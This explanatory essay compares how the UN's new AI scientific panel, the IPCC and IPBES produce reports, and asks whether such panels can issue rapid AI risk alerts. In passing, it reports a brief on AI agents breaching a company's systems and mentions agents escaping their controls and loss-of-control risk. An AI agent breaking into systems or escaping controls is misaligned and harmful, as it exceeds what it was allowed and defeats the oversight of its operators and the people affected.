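# Whether scientific assessment panels can issue rapid AI risk alerts

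## What the UN scientific panel on AI may publish, and what counts as a rapid alert

A scientific assessment panel is a standing group of experts who read the published research on a subject and tell governments what it shows and how confident they are in it. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The newest is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Panel), whose 40 members the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026.

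Governments set up the older panels for subjects such as climate and biodiversity, where evidence builds up over years. AI changes over months and sometimes days, and people disagree about whether a panel can warn of a danger that moves that fast. Some think panels are too slow by design. Others blame most of the delay on governments, which approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, and think a panel without that step can be quick. Still others would keep panels to assessments and have another body issue the warnings. The question is a practical one for the AI Panel because UN officials already describe it as an early-warning system.

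### How an alert differs from an assessment

An assessment is a structured review of existing evidence in which experts state what they know and how confident they are. An alert is a short public statement that a specific danger is present or near, issued while there is still time to act.

The first assessment from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a preliminary report released in July, runs to nearly 60 pages, cites more than 380 works and covers seven fields, from education to security. Its purpose was to give governments a common set of facts before a meeting in Geneva, and the members knew the meeting date from the start. An alert would need a page or two, written for readers who can act on the danger that week, and the panel could not know its deadline in advance.

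The standard of proof differs too. An assessment can report a finding if the literature supports it, and otherwise list the matter as an open question with little harm done. Someone deciding whether to issue an alert has to weigh the risk of missing a real danger against the risk of a false alarm. Suppose the danger is real with probability $p$, a timely warning would prevent harm $H$, and a false alarm would cause harm $C$. Warning is worth it when $pH > (1-p)C$, or $p > C/(H+C)$. If $H$ is twenty times $C$, a probability of about 5% is enough, which is far below what a reviewer would accept for an established finding.

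Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the AI Panel, made a similar argument to diplomats on 19 June 2026, according to the automatic transcript of the UN General Assembly's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). He argued that strong evidence will always lag behind the technology, so governments must sometimes decide without it and let the size of the stakes guide them. He was talking about government decisions, not the Panel's own threshold for speaking.

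$C$ may be large for a body that depends entirely on trust. At a September event, covered by AFP in The Straits Times (*UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*), Bengio separated what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, where experts still disagree. He added that anyone who shouts loudly can expect someone else to shout just as loudly. Most early alerts would be based on such extrapolation.

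### Members, co-chairs and secretariat

The UN General Assembly founded the Panel through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities*. The Assembly adopted it on 26 August 2025, and its voting record shows that no state asked for a vote. The idea for the Panel came from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI.

Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or employer. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN staff may not serve, and all members must disclose conflicts of interest throughout their term. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and the Assembly appointed 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, on the Secretary-General's recommendation. Some members work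 in industry, including Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind.

The Panel held its first meeting online on 3 March 2026. It elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs, under the Assembly's rule that one co-chair come from a developed country and one from a developing country. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the members that they were in "a race against time" and had a few months to settle their working methods and deliver a first assessment (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

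Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, coordinates a secretariat with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The Assembly asked for this support "within existing resources" and invited donors to add to it. In June Bengio was still asking states to pay for further in-person meetings. Staff and funding affect how fast the AI Panel can work because its members have other jobs. While drafting the first report, most of them attended two or three meetings a week, and Ressa said they had given far more time than they expected.

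### What the Panel may publish

The General Assembly gave the AI Panel three ways to address governments:

- one annual report, which the Panel presents at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested parties;
- thematic briefs, short reports on one issue, "as it deems necessary";
- updates on its work up to twice a year, in which the co-chairs brief the General Assembly and hear the views of states.

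The annual report is too infrequent for urgent warnings. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the next report after the preliminary one of 1 July 2026 is due for the Dialogue of May 2027. A danger discovered on 2 July would therefore have waited ten months. The updates are also unsuitable, because they are conversations about the Panel's progress and their dates depend on the Assembly's timetable. The briefs are the only remaining option for a rapid alert.

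The Panel's mandate doesn't make clear whether it can publish thematic briefs separately from its annual report. The Assembly asked for a single summary report each year, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary", which could mean that the briefs are chapters of that report. But the Panel's members wrote in their preliminary report that briefs come in addition to the annual report and that they plan to issue them "on pressing issues as they arise". The European Union's delegate took the same view in June. India's delegate asked for "strict adherence" to the agreed mandate but didn't raise this clause. The Panel has since acted on its own reading. Its first brief, on 21 September 2026, was about a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced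 the brief.

Two limits apply to everything the Panel publishes. The first is that it may deal only with non-military matters. The members took this to exclude military uses of AI, autonomous weapons, and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military domain. Bengio told the UN General Assembly that the Panel can still address attacks by criminals or terrorists. The hard case would be an AI-driven cyberattack if nobody could identify the attackers in the first days. If the Panel published on the attack and a state's armed forces turned out to be behind it, the Panel would have exceeded its mandate, so a cautious member could reasonably want to wait.

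The other limit is that the Panel may not prescribe policy. Both co-chairs defend this. Bengio argued at a press conference on 1 July, the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*, that recommendations would politicise the Panel and damage its ability to supply evidence. Leaving policy to others is sensible for an assessment, but it makes an alert less useful, because a good alert usually includes an instruction, such as to install a patch or leave the building. The Panel can say that a class of AI agents escapes its controls, but it cannot tell anyone to switch those agents off.

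### Who has to agree before a text goes out

The main difference between the AI Panel and the IPCC is who controls the final text. Governments have a say in the IPCC's summaries. The AI Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to its FAQ, and the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. In the preliminary report, the Panel's members also claim "full discretion" over its content. Bengio told reporters that people who had watched the political wrangling over the IPCC's executive summary had advised the Panel to keep science and policy separate.

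The panel is independent of governments, but its 40 members still have to agree with one another. No written rules of procedure appear to be public, so the best account of how they reach agreement came from the co-chairs in June. Seven working groups drafted the preliminary report, and every member could read any draft and join any meeting. A smaller group with volunteers from each working group met weekly to make urgent editorial decisions. Each member then read the whole text and approved or rejected it, but no single member could block the majority's view. Members who rejected the text could have had their disagreement recorded at the end of the report, though nobody used this option.

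The members set themselves a standard of "broad consensus", which is looser than unanimity. They must agree with the findings overall, but no member has to endorse every point. However, this account covers one long report, and the co-chairs did not say whether a brief goes through the same steps or whether a smaller group could speak for the 40 members in an emergency.

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the UN's negotiations on AI, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* in June 2026 that bodies between science and policy rest on "a fragile equilibrium". Scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, and governments need assessments that take account of political realities. The AI Panel's design favours scientists' independence, which helps it work quickly but may make governments less likely to heed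 it.

### The "early-warning system" and the mandate

In their FAQ, UN officials describe the AI Panel as an "early-warning system and evidence engine", and they repeat the phrase several times on the same page. A press release for the preliminary report describes the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) as "designed to move with the technology". Some delegations have adopted the early-warning language. Uganda's delegate called the Panel a critical global early-warning system, Indonesia's spoke of its early-warning nature, and France's urged the Panel's members not to be afraid of sounding the warning bell.

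Resolution 79/325 does not provide for rapid alerts. The UN General Assembly asked for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and the words "alert" and "warning" do not appear in the text. The Assembly also did not require the Panel to monitor AI systems, specify what events should prompt it to speak, set a deadline, or give it the right to demand data from companies.

Part of the gap arises because "early warning" can mean either foresight, such as a long-range drought forecast, or an alarm. UN officials mostly seem to mean foresight. Their answer to how the Panel will cope with the pace of AI is that "regular" assessments will help policymakers anticipate risks. The claim of early warning is fair in that sense, but it would mislead a reader who expects an alarm.

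In June, the European Union's delegate said that AI capabilities outpace annual reports and asked what mechanisms the Panel was considering for "interim advisories or rapid response assessments". Ressa listed subjects for briefs, which are short assessments, including the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and uses of AI in space and financial markets. Bengio spoke about the lag between the technology and studies of its effects. Neither co-chair described a procedure for issuing an urgent statement.

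The mandate doesn't forbid a rapid alert, though. The phrase "as it deems necessary" lets the Panel choose the subject, length and timing of a brief, so it could in principle publish two pages within a week. The members also wrote that they stand ready to take on new tasks from member states, so the Assembly could add an alert function. The co-chairs can also give warnings in person. On 1 July, Bengio told reporters, about the chance that AI will speed up AI research, that his role was "to raise a warning here that this could happen and we're not ready". Such a remark takes no drafting time, but it carries the weight of one eminent scientist rather than that of a text approved by 40 people.

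### Three speeds of danger

Whether a panel can be fast enough depends on what it is supposed to be fast about. AI dangers come at roughly three speeds.

An incident, such as AI agents breaking into a company's systems, unfolds over hours or days. Only the people running the machines can stop it, and they don't need a panel to tell them about it. An outside alert is useful mainly to others who run similar systems and might be affected next.

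A capability jump is a sudden gain in what AI systems can do. People usually recognize it over weeks, as developers publish test results and outsiders check them. As an example, Bengio told the diplomats in June that the most advanced systems had become capable enough for people without expertise to use them to launch cyberattacks. An alert is most useful for this kind of event because defenders benefit from every week of notice before such abilities spread, and few governments can test the systems themselves.

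Trends run over months or years. The preliminary report includes several. One study found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Ressa pointed to another trend at the press conference. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. An ordinary report can deal with a trend, and an alert adds little unless the trend crosses a threshold that people had agreed in advance to treat as alarming.

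The categories overlap. A breach may last three days while the behaviour behind it has been developing for years. A publication that comes far too late for the breach can therefore still be timely for the trend.

### Elapsed time and its stages

The measure of speed here is elapsed time, the number of days from when the key facts became public to when a body published on them. This is generous to the panel, because if a company keeps an incident secret for two months, the measure excludes those months, even though the delay matters to anyone in danger. The acceptable delay also depends on the kind of danger. Thirty days is far too slow for an incident in progress, tolerable for many capability jumps and quick for a trend.

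The total has six parts, and the AI Panel's position differs from one to the next.

1. Detection: someone on the panel notices that the facts matter. The AI Panel has no monitoring duty, so this depends on what its members happen to read and hear.
2. Access to evidence: the panel gets hold of logs, test results or studies good enough to rely on. Bengio told the diplomats that studies of AI's effects take months or years to appear.
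3. Decision to speak: the members agree that the matter deserves a publication. The AI Panel can do this alone and at any time, but has no published trigger that would force the question.
4. Drafting: the members wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half, by Ressa's account. A brief on one event should take less.
5. Review: other experts check the draft. The AI Panel has its members' own sign-off, and Bengio has spoken of a possible mechanism for consulting outsiders, which could improve the texts and would probably slow them down.
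6. Approval: an outside authority consents to the text. For the AI Panel this takes no time, because no such authority exists.

The stages can overlap, so the total may be less than their sum. For a sense of scale, the preliminary report came out on 1 July with figures only through May, so its newest data was about a month old even though it didn't have to wait for government approval. How much time the AI Panel saves by skipping the sixth stage depends on how long that stage takes where governments require it.

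## The case that panels are too slow: how IPCC and IPBES reports are made

The IPCC's special report on global warming of 1.5°C took nearly 34 months from the day governments requested it. They spent only six days, in October 2018, approving its summary. People who believe that panels are too slow by design can point to the rest of that time, because much of it went into work that any careful panel would have to do.

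The argument is that people trust a panel because experts from many countries and schools of thought write its reports, other experts criticize the drafts, and, in the IPCC's case, governments agree to the text. Each step takes weeks or months. By this reasoning, a panel that skips them to publish within days gives people no more reason to believe it than any other group of scientists. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), have finished enough reports to test this argument.

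### Approval, adoption and acceptance

The IPCC (2013) defines three levels of government consent in Appendix A to the *Principles Governing IPCC Work*, its rulebook for producing reports.

Approval is the strictest form of endorsement and applies to the Summary for Policymakers, the short opening section that most officials read. Government delegates discuss it line by line, with its authors present, until they agree on every sentence.

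Adoption goes section by section, about a page or less at a time. The IPCC uses it mainly for the longer part of a Synthesis Report, which brings together the findings of a whole round of assessment.

Acceptance is the loosest form of endorsement. Delegates agree that the text gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of its subject, without going through the wording. The cover must then carry a notice that they have not approved the text in detail. The chapters of a special report, which run to hundreds of pages, are accepted in this way. A government can therefore contest individual sentences in the summary but has little say over the wording of the chapters, although the authors must afterwards edit the chapters wherever they conflict with the approved summary.

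Line-by-line approval is slow, but an alert would be very short. The rulebook allows five to seven working days for a Synthesis Report with a summary of five to ten pages and a longer report of 30 to 50 pages. At that pace, delegates could probably settle a two-page alert in a day or so. Getting about 195 delegations into one meeting, with time to study the text beforehand, would be harder. Under the rulebook, governments receive the revised drafts of a Synthesis Report eight weeks before the session.

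### The steps of an IPCC special report

A special report assesses one issue. Ben Orlove, a lead author on the IPCC's 2019 oceans report, explained in the Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning* that the panel considers countries' requests for such reports. Only the member governments in session can agree to one, and they meet about twice a year, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the IPCC's current deadlock. A request that arrives just after a session can wait about six months for an answer.

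The next step is scoping. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected officers nominate experts for a meeting that drafts an outline. Governments then meet for a second time, before any of the report has been written, to consider the outline and decide whether to prepare the report and, if so, its scope, chapters, schedule and budget.

The officers then choose authors from lists that governments and observers supply, and may add other experts whose work they know. They must balance scientific viewpoints, regions, men and women, and newcomers and veterans. The authors write a first draft from the published literature. They may use unpublished material only if they can justify using it and reviewers can obtain it.

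Three rounds of comment follow:

- experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks and for no less than six;
- governments and experts review the second draft, together with a first version of the summary, for at least eight weeks;
- governments send written comments on the final draft of the summary, again for at least eight weeks.

The authors revise the text after each round, and review editors, who had no part in writing the chapter, help ensure that the revision is fair. The three rounds last at least 6, 8 and 8 weeks, so the report is out for comment for at least 22 weeks, or about five months, not counting time for writing. Only the member governments can shorten these minimums.

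The drafts are confidential throughout this period. The IPCC treats them as "pre-decisional" and forbids reviewers to quote or cite them. This is a sensible way to keep half-finished claims about a slow-moving subject out of the news, but if the danger were moving fast, several hundred people might know of an alarming finding for a year or more before the panel could tell the public.

At the end, delegates approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters. Once an IPCC working group has approved the summary, the full membership can note disagreements but cannot change the text.

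### Two shortcuts

The same rulebook contains two quicker routes, and both have a drawback that matters for alerts.

An IPCC Technical Paper doesn't go to a plenary vote. Lead authors write it, experts and governments comment for at least four weeks, governments comment for at least another four, and the authors finish it with the IPCC's officers acting as an editorial board. The two review periods could be over in two months. But a Technical Paper may use only material already in IPCC reports and in the parts of cited studies that those reports relied on, so it can't include a newly discovered danger.

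The other route is a workshop or expert meeting, whose proceedings can include new material and need no formal review. But governments must agree to the meeting beforehand, and the proceedings must state that the IPCC does not endorse their conclusions. IPBES used a workshop for its 2020 report on pandemics, which came out within months and without government approval. Under the IPCC's rules, a fast text can have the panel's authority only if it restates old findings.

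### The 1.5°C report, month by month

The request came from the 2015 Paris climate conference, which had written a 1.5°C goal into its agreement. Delegates knew that scientists had studied 1.5°C of warming much less than they had studied 2°C. They asked the IPCC to deliver the report in 2018, and the IPCC agreed at its next session.

| Stage | When | Length (rounded) | Comments received |
|---|---|---|---|
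| Request, then acceptance by the IPCC | December 2015 to April 2016 | 4 months | |
| Scoping meeting and agreement on the outline | April to October 2016 | 6 months | |
| Choice of authors and first draft | October 2016 to July 2017 | 9 months | |
| Review by experts | August and September 2017 | 2 months | 12,895 |
| Second draft | October to December 2017 | 3 months | |
| Review by experts and governments | January and February 2018 | 2 months | 25,476 |
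| Final draft | March to May 2018 | 3 months | |
| Written comments from governments | June and July 2018 | 2 months | 3,630 |
| Last revisions | August and September 2018 | 2 months | |
| Line-by-line approval | 1 to 6 October 2018 | 6 days | |

The IPCC (2018) gave the comment counts and listed the people involved when it released the summary. The report had 14 coordinating lead authors, 60 lead authors and 17 review editors. These 91 people lived in 40 countries, and another 133 experts contributed text. They cited over 6,000 works. The three rounds brought 42,001 comments, which the IPCC publishes with the authors' responses. That is about 570 comments for each of the 74 people who led the writing, most of whom also had university jobs.

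The table also helps separate the two explanations for delay. Governments account for about 14 of the months. Ten went on their consideration of the request and the outline at the start, and four on their final comments, the revisions that followed and the approval session at the end. The other 19 or 20 months went on choosing authors, writing, and review that included experts. Without any government role, a report made this way would still have taken more than a year and a half, which is the best evidence for the view that the method itself is slow.

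The time the IPCC took over its 2018 report is weaker evidence of slowness than it looks, because governments chose the deadline. Delegates in Paris asked the IPCC to deliver a report in 2018, and it did. We don't know how fast the same authors could have worked if governments had wanted 30 pages by the following summer. The AI Panel's members drafted their preliminary report in about a month and a half, with no outside review on the IPCC's scale. The months in the table reflect both how thorough the work was and how much time people had.

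### Inside an approval session

The session on the 1.5°C report took place in Incheon, South Korea. More than 500 participants from over 130 countries attended, according to the *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that sends reporters into UN environmental talks. All three IPCC working groups met together for the first time and went through the summary line by line all week and through the last night. The IPCC (2018) gives the dates as 1 to 5 October, but delegates finished on the 6th. The IPCC released the summary two days later.

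Observer organisations may also speak. The Quaker United Nations Office writes in *IPCC presents its Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5C* that it intervened four times to strengthen findings it considered important, including one on changes in people's behaviour. Piers Forster, a lead author who spent the week in the room, told the Priestley International Centre for Climate, the Leeds institute he directed, that he was "exhausted but elated".

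IPBES works in much the same way. In February 2026 its members met in Manchester to approve the summary of an assessment of how businesses depend on and affect nature. The Nature-based Solutions Initiative's *At the interface of science and policy* (2026) describes more than 150 delegations and over 1,000 delegates working on the wording of one document, which a colleague of the writer called "bonkers".

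On Saturday 7 February, the last day of negotiations, IPBES chair David Obura reminded delegates that their time was nearly up and asked them to move quickly through the remaining background messages, the paragraphs that support the summary's main points. They did not finish reading those paragraphs until late afternoon, and they argued over tables and figures into the night, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *IPBES 12 Highlights* (2026). The Biodiversity Consultancy's *The IPBES Assessment* (2026) reports that they stopped at 11:59 p.m., after five days on the wording. Governments formally approved the summary the next morning.

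These meetings are exhausting, but both sessions turned a contested draft into an agreed text in under a week. A group that wanted to approve urgent warnings line by line would struggle more with the months of preparation needed beforehand than with the debate itself.

### Other special reports and the IPBES fast track

The 1.5°C report was quick by these panels' standards. The table shows the number of months between the session where governments agreed on the outline, or told IPBES to begin, and the session where they approved the summary.

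| Report | Start | Approval | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, extreme events and disasters | April 2009 | November 2011 | 31 |
| IPCC, 1.5°C | October 2016 | October 2018 | 24 |
| IPCC, climate change and land | March 2017 | August 2019 | 29 |
| IPCC, ocean and frozen regions | March 2017 | September 2019 | 30 |
| IPCC, cities | August 2024 | expected by 2027 | 29 or more |
| IPBES, pollination (fast track) | December 2013 | February 2016 | 26 |
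| IPBES, global assessment | February 2016 | May 2019 | 39 |
| IPBES, business and biodiversity (fast track) | July 2022 | February 2026 | 43 |

The count leaves out the time before the outline, which was ten months for the 1.5°C report and eight years for the report on cities. Governments decided in 2016 that the IPCC's next round of work would include the cities report, and they agreed on its outline in 2024. The IPCC plans to complete the report by 2027.

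IPBES has a fast track, a shortened procedure for assessments of a single theme or method, but its record gives little reason to expect that changing panels' rules would speed them up. The fast-track pollination report took 26 months, about the same as an ordinary IPCC special report. The business report, also on the fast track, took longer than the global assessment, which covered the whole state of nature and did not use the fast track.

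The IPBES (2026) record of the business summary places the decision to begin at the ninth session, which it dates to July 2023, but that session met in July 2022. Counting from the 2023 date would give 31 months. The 2022 date fits Future Earth's *IPBES 12th Plenary*, which reports that 79 experts from 35 countries and regions developed the report over three years. In the same account, Obura called the report the "first-ever fast-track" assessment, although IPBES had put the pollination report on its fast track a decade earlier.

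Part of the delay comes from the meeting schedule. IPBES had planned to complete the business assessment in 2025 for its twelfth session, which met in Manchester in February 2026. At that session, members set the next meeting for the second half of 2027 and the one after it for the second half of 2028, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026). A report that just missed the Manchester session would have had to wait at least 16 months for approval.

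Every report in the table took at least two years. The reports differ in subject, size, procedure and panel, so their similar pace is probably due in part to the panel model. But they all went through government approval and were planned around sessions that governments had scheduled, so the table can't show how long a panel without those sessions would take.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

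The IPCC's full assessments are slower still. The sixth took nearly eight years, from October 2015 to July 2023, according to CarbonCopy. Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) reports that delegates are deadlocked over when to publish the seventh (AR7), a question they expected to settle in minutes.

AR7 will have three main volumes, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions. One group of countries wants all three in time for the global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. Another group, whose most outspoken members include India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, wants one or more of the volumes to come later. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that the October meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth session in a row at which governments failed to agree on dates. Jim Skea,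 the IPCC's chair, suspended the meeting on 16 October and called it a "profound disappointment". Delegates had not agreed on a budget for the rest of the cycle either.

Governments have narrowed the choice to four timetables (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). The last volume would appear in September 2028 under the fastest and in July 2029 under the slowest, so governments have spent nearly three years on a difference of ten months. The IPCC's secretariat asked delegates to keep 1 to 3 December 2026 free to resume the suspended session online.

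The countries that want more time have a serious argument. "If you have a process that goes very quickly … it wouldn't be inclusive," Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya at the IPCC, told Reuters. Scientists in poorer countries may struggle to publish their research before the cut-off date or to take time off from paid jobs for unpaid IPCC work. According to an earlier Carbon Brief report on the Lima session, small government departments would also have to review several long reports back to back. The AI Panel faces the same problem. Its 40 members have very different working lives, and a text that a few well-resourced members write over a weekend will reflect those members most.

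Others see obstruction. In Bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), a former government delegate and IPCC author with three decades' experience argues that several governments are using the consensus rule to slow the process, so that new science arrives only after diplomatic deadlines have passed. The practical result is similar either way. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (Varadhan, 2026) reported that countries may have to decide their next steps on climate without an agreed view on questions such as how much warming could be reversed.

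The deadlock over AR7 is a less useful example for the argument about speed than the 1.5°C report, because it has not yet held up the science. Scientists have been working on AR7 since 2025 while governments argue. The deadlock does show that member states can delay a panel when they control its calendar. The AI Panel's members can publish a brief without a vote by states, but they too rely on contributions that governments can withhold.

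### What 30 months would mean in AI

The trend in AI task lengths, with its doubling time of four to seven months, gives a sense of what such delays would mean for AI. The IPCC needed 30 months to go from accepting the request for the 1.5°C report to approving it. If a quantity doubles every $d$ months, it grows in $t$ months by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}.$$

With $t = 30$, this gives $2^{30/7} \approx 20$ for the slower doubling time and $2^{30/4} \approx 180$ for the faster one. If an AI system could complete a one-hour programming task on the day a panel accepted a request for a report, its successors would be completing tasks of 20 to 180 hours by the time governments approved the report. That is between half a week and more than a month of a person's work. Over the same 30 months the planet warms by about 0.05°C, at the present rate of roughly 0.2°C per decade, so the climate a report describes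 has changed little by the time the report is approved.

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accept the general point. They call the lag between evidence and technology an "evidence dilemma" for governments and write that AI development is outpacing earlier expert assessments. ChatGPT, one of their examples of speed, reached 100 million users in two months, which is about how long an IPCC draft spends in one round of review.

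However, the figures of 20 and 180 leave out a good deal.

The calculation rests on one study of one kind of work and assumes that the trend will continue for another 30 months. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four increases the result ninefold, so the calculation supports no claim more precise than "much more capable".

Task length is also a poor measure of danger. A system that can work for 20 times as long might be no more dangerous if its gains are in bookkeeping software, or it might have become able to break into a hospital's network unaided. A panel would need evidence about dangerous new abilities like this, which a curve of average performance doesn't provide.

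The most important omission is the age of the evidence. A report that takes 30 months to make can include much newer findings. The 1.5°C report could use papers that journals had accepted by mid-May 2018, less than five months before the approval session. Over five months, the same formula gives a factor between 1.6 and 2.4. An AI report made by the IPCC's method would therefore be somewhat out of date on publication, but by far less than a factor of 180.

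This correction helps with dangers that fit the outline. Authors who already have a chapter on cyberattacks can add a new finding about them in the last months before publication. But a danger that nobody foresaw at the scoping meeting has no chapter and no authors, and adding a chapter would mean going back to the governments. Even a late addition has to wait for publication, so it doesn't help a reader who needs the finding in March if the report comes out in October.

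Some findings also stay accurate longer than others. "The best system can complete tasks of four hours" is wrong within months, while a finding about how fast task length doubles may hold for years. The IPCC's method could therefore produce a useful report on an AI trend. For a capability jump, the 22 weeks of compulsory comment alone would take up most of the time in which a warning is useful, and the method is far too slow for an incident that lasts three days.

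### What the slow process buys

People who defend the IPCC's procedures usually accept that the process is slow. They argue that the time is needed to make reports accurate and to get governments' consent, and that a quick panel would achieve neither. The best-known test of the claim about accuracy is a mistake that appeared in an IPCC report.

The IPCC stated in the Asia chapter of its fourth assessment, published in 2007, that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Glaciers of that size can't melt so fast. The date came from a report by WWF, the conservation group, which had relied on remarks in the press, and no peer-reviewed study supported it. Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but the chapter team did not follow up on their questions. The IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated in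 January 2010, nearly three years after publishing it.

In its defence, the IPCC pointed out that no exercise of this size can be free of errors, according to a summary at the time by IISD, a Canadian research institute that reports on UN environmental talks. The IPCC also listed its existing safeguards: broad author teams, full treatment of the literature, two stages of independently monitored review, and word-by-word approval of the summaries.

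The episode offers some support to both sides. The false date appeared in a chapter that governments had accepted, but not in the more heavily scrutinized Summary for Policymakers, which they had approved line by line. That supports the defenders, although one case can't show that line-by-line reading was the reason. However, the mistake survived every round of review that the rules required for the chapter. The reviewers had done their job, but somebody needed to act on two or three comments among thousands, and more weeks of review would not have helped with that. One person assigned to trace every startling number to its original source might have caught the mistake in an afternoon.

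A rapid alert could use that kind of checking. It would make a handful of claims instead of thousands, so a small team could trace each of them to a log, a test result or a named witness within a day or two. But often nobody outside the company concerned can trace the evidence about a new danger.

The IPCC was also slow to reform its procedures. In March 2010, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and IPCC chair Rajendra Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, a body founded by the world's science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. The council delivered its recommendations that August. At a session in Kampala in November 2011, the IPCC (2011) made decisions on the quality and efficiency of reviews, whether expert reviewers should be anonymous, and how approval sessions should run. In June 2012, 27 months after the request, the IPCC (2012) announced that it had finished implementing the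 recommendations. Its rulebook now also has a protocol for investigating and correcting possible errors, which any body that issues quick warnings would need from its first day.

The claim about consent is harder to test and may be the stronger of the two. Reuters reports that IPCC findings carry weight because hundreds of experts write them and every member state approves them, and that courts have cited them in rulings. A government whose delegates spent a week negotiating a summary can't easily disown it afterwards. That is a large advantage when the aim is a treaty that has to last for decades. It matters less when a few hundred security teams need to check their systems within days, because they have to believe the warning but don't need their governments to have approved it.

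## The case that panels can move quickly: reports issued without government approval

Scientific panels have published reports without government approval several times. The fastest of these took months, whereas the IPCC usually takes years, but none took days. Among the best-known cases, excluding the AI Panel's own first brief, the quickest group report came out about three months after the newest events it described. The quickest text of any kind was a note by one chairman, which took about six weeks.

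This record partly supports the view that governments cause most of the delay, but one panel that needed no one's approval still took almost three years.

### IPBES and COVID-19

IPBES had reason to act quickly on COVID-19 because its field includes how damage to nature helps diseases pass from wild animals to people. Its ordinary assessments need a decision by member governments, and even the fast-track ones have taken more than two years. In 2020 two small bodies inside IPBES, the Bureau (its elected officers) and the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel (which oversees its scientific work), decided to hold an online workshop instead. Officially, the workshop was a step towards planning a later assessment of the links between biodiversity, water, food and health.

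IPBES's *Report on the workshop on biodiversity and pandemics* (2021) gives the dates, from which the length of each stage follows.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 27 to 31 July | 5 |
| Writing | 1 August to 1 October | 62 |
| Outside review | 2 to 16 October | 15 |
| Revision | 17 to 28 October | 12 |
| Launch | 29 October | |

The Expert Panel chose 22 authors from 116 people nominated by governments and other organisations. They reviewed existing research on how infections pass from animals to people, what drives pandemics and how to prevent them. In October, 66 outside reviewers sent about 1,400 comments on the draft, and the authors had 12 days to address them. IPBES launched the report as plain text. Waiting for the designed version, which it published on 9 December, would have delayed the launch by almost six weeks.

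IPBES gave up its members' endorsement to issue the report this quickly. Anne Larigauderie, its executive secretary, told the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, that the report carries a "prominent disclaimer". According to the disclaimer, the IPBES plenary, where all member governments meet, has not reviewed, endorsed or approved the report or any of its conclusions.

The report was far too late to warn anyone about COVID-19. It was launched in October 2020, 232 days after the World Health Organization described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March. But the report covered the conditions that produce pandemics, which change over decades, so October 2020 was early enough.

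Of the 232 days, 138 passed between the WHO's statement and the start of the workshop, where the experts first met. Before then, IPBES had to decide to act, call for nominations and pick participants. The AI Panel could skip most of these steps because the General Assembly has already appointed its 40 members.

However, a small group chosen quickly may be unbalanced. Three of the workshop's 22 participants, including its chair, Peter Daszak, listed EcoHealth Alliance, a US research organisation, as an affiliation. If the AI Panel gave an urgent brief to five or six of its members, its limit of two people per affiliation would do little to keep that smaller group balanced.

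### The ozone hole and the Ozone Trends Panel

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 scientists published two reports of ozone loss. One described a large and sudden loss over Antarctica each spring. The other, based on satellite data, described large losses worldwide since 1979. The main suspected cause was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans.

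NASA and four partners, including the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), set up the Ozone Trends Panel in October 1986 to check whether the claims were true. More than 100 scientists from 12 countries took part. No assembly of governments had to vote on the text, and according to NASA the panel released a summary of its findings on 15 March 1988. That was 17 months after it started work and at least 26 months after the two reports.

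The panel spent much of its time on work that assessment panels don't normally do. Its chair, Robert Watson, wrote in his introduction to the report that, besides reviewing the published literature, members reanalysed nearly all the ground-based and satellite measurements of ozone and applied a single method of estimating errors to the data on how ozone varies with height.

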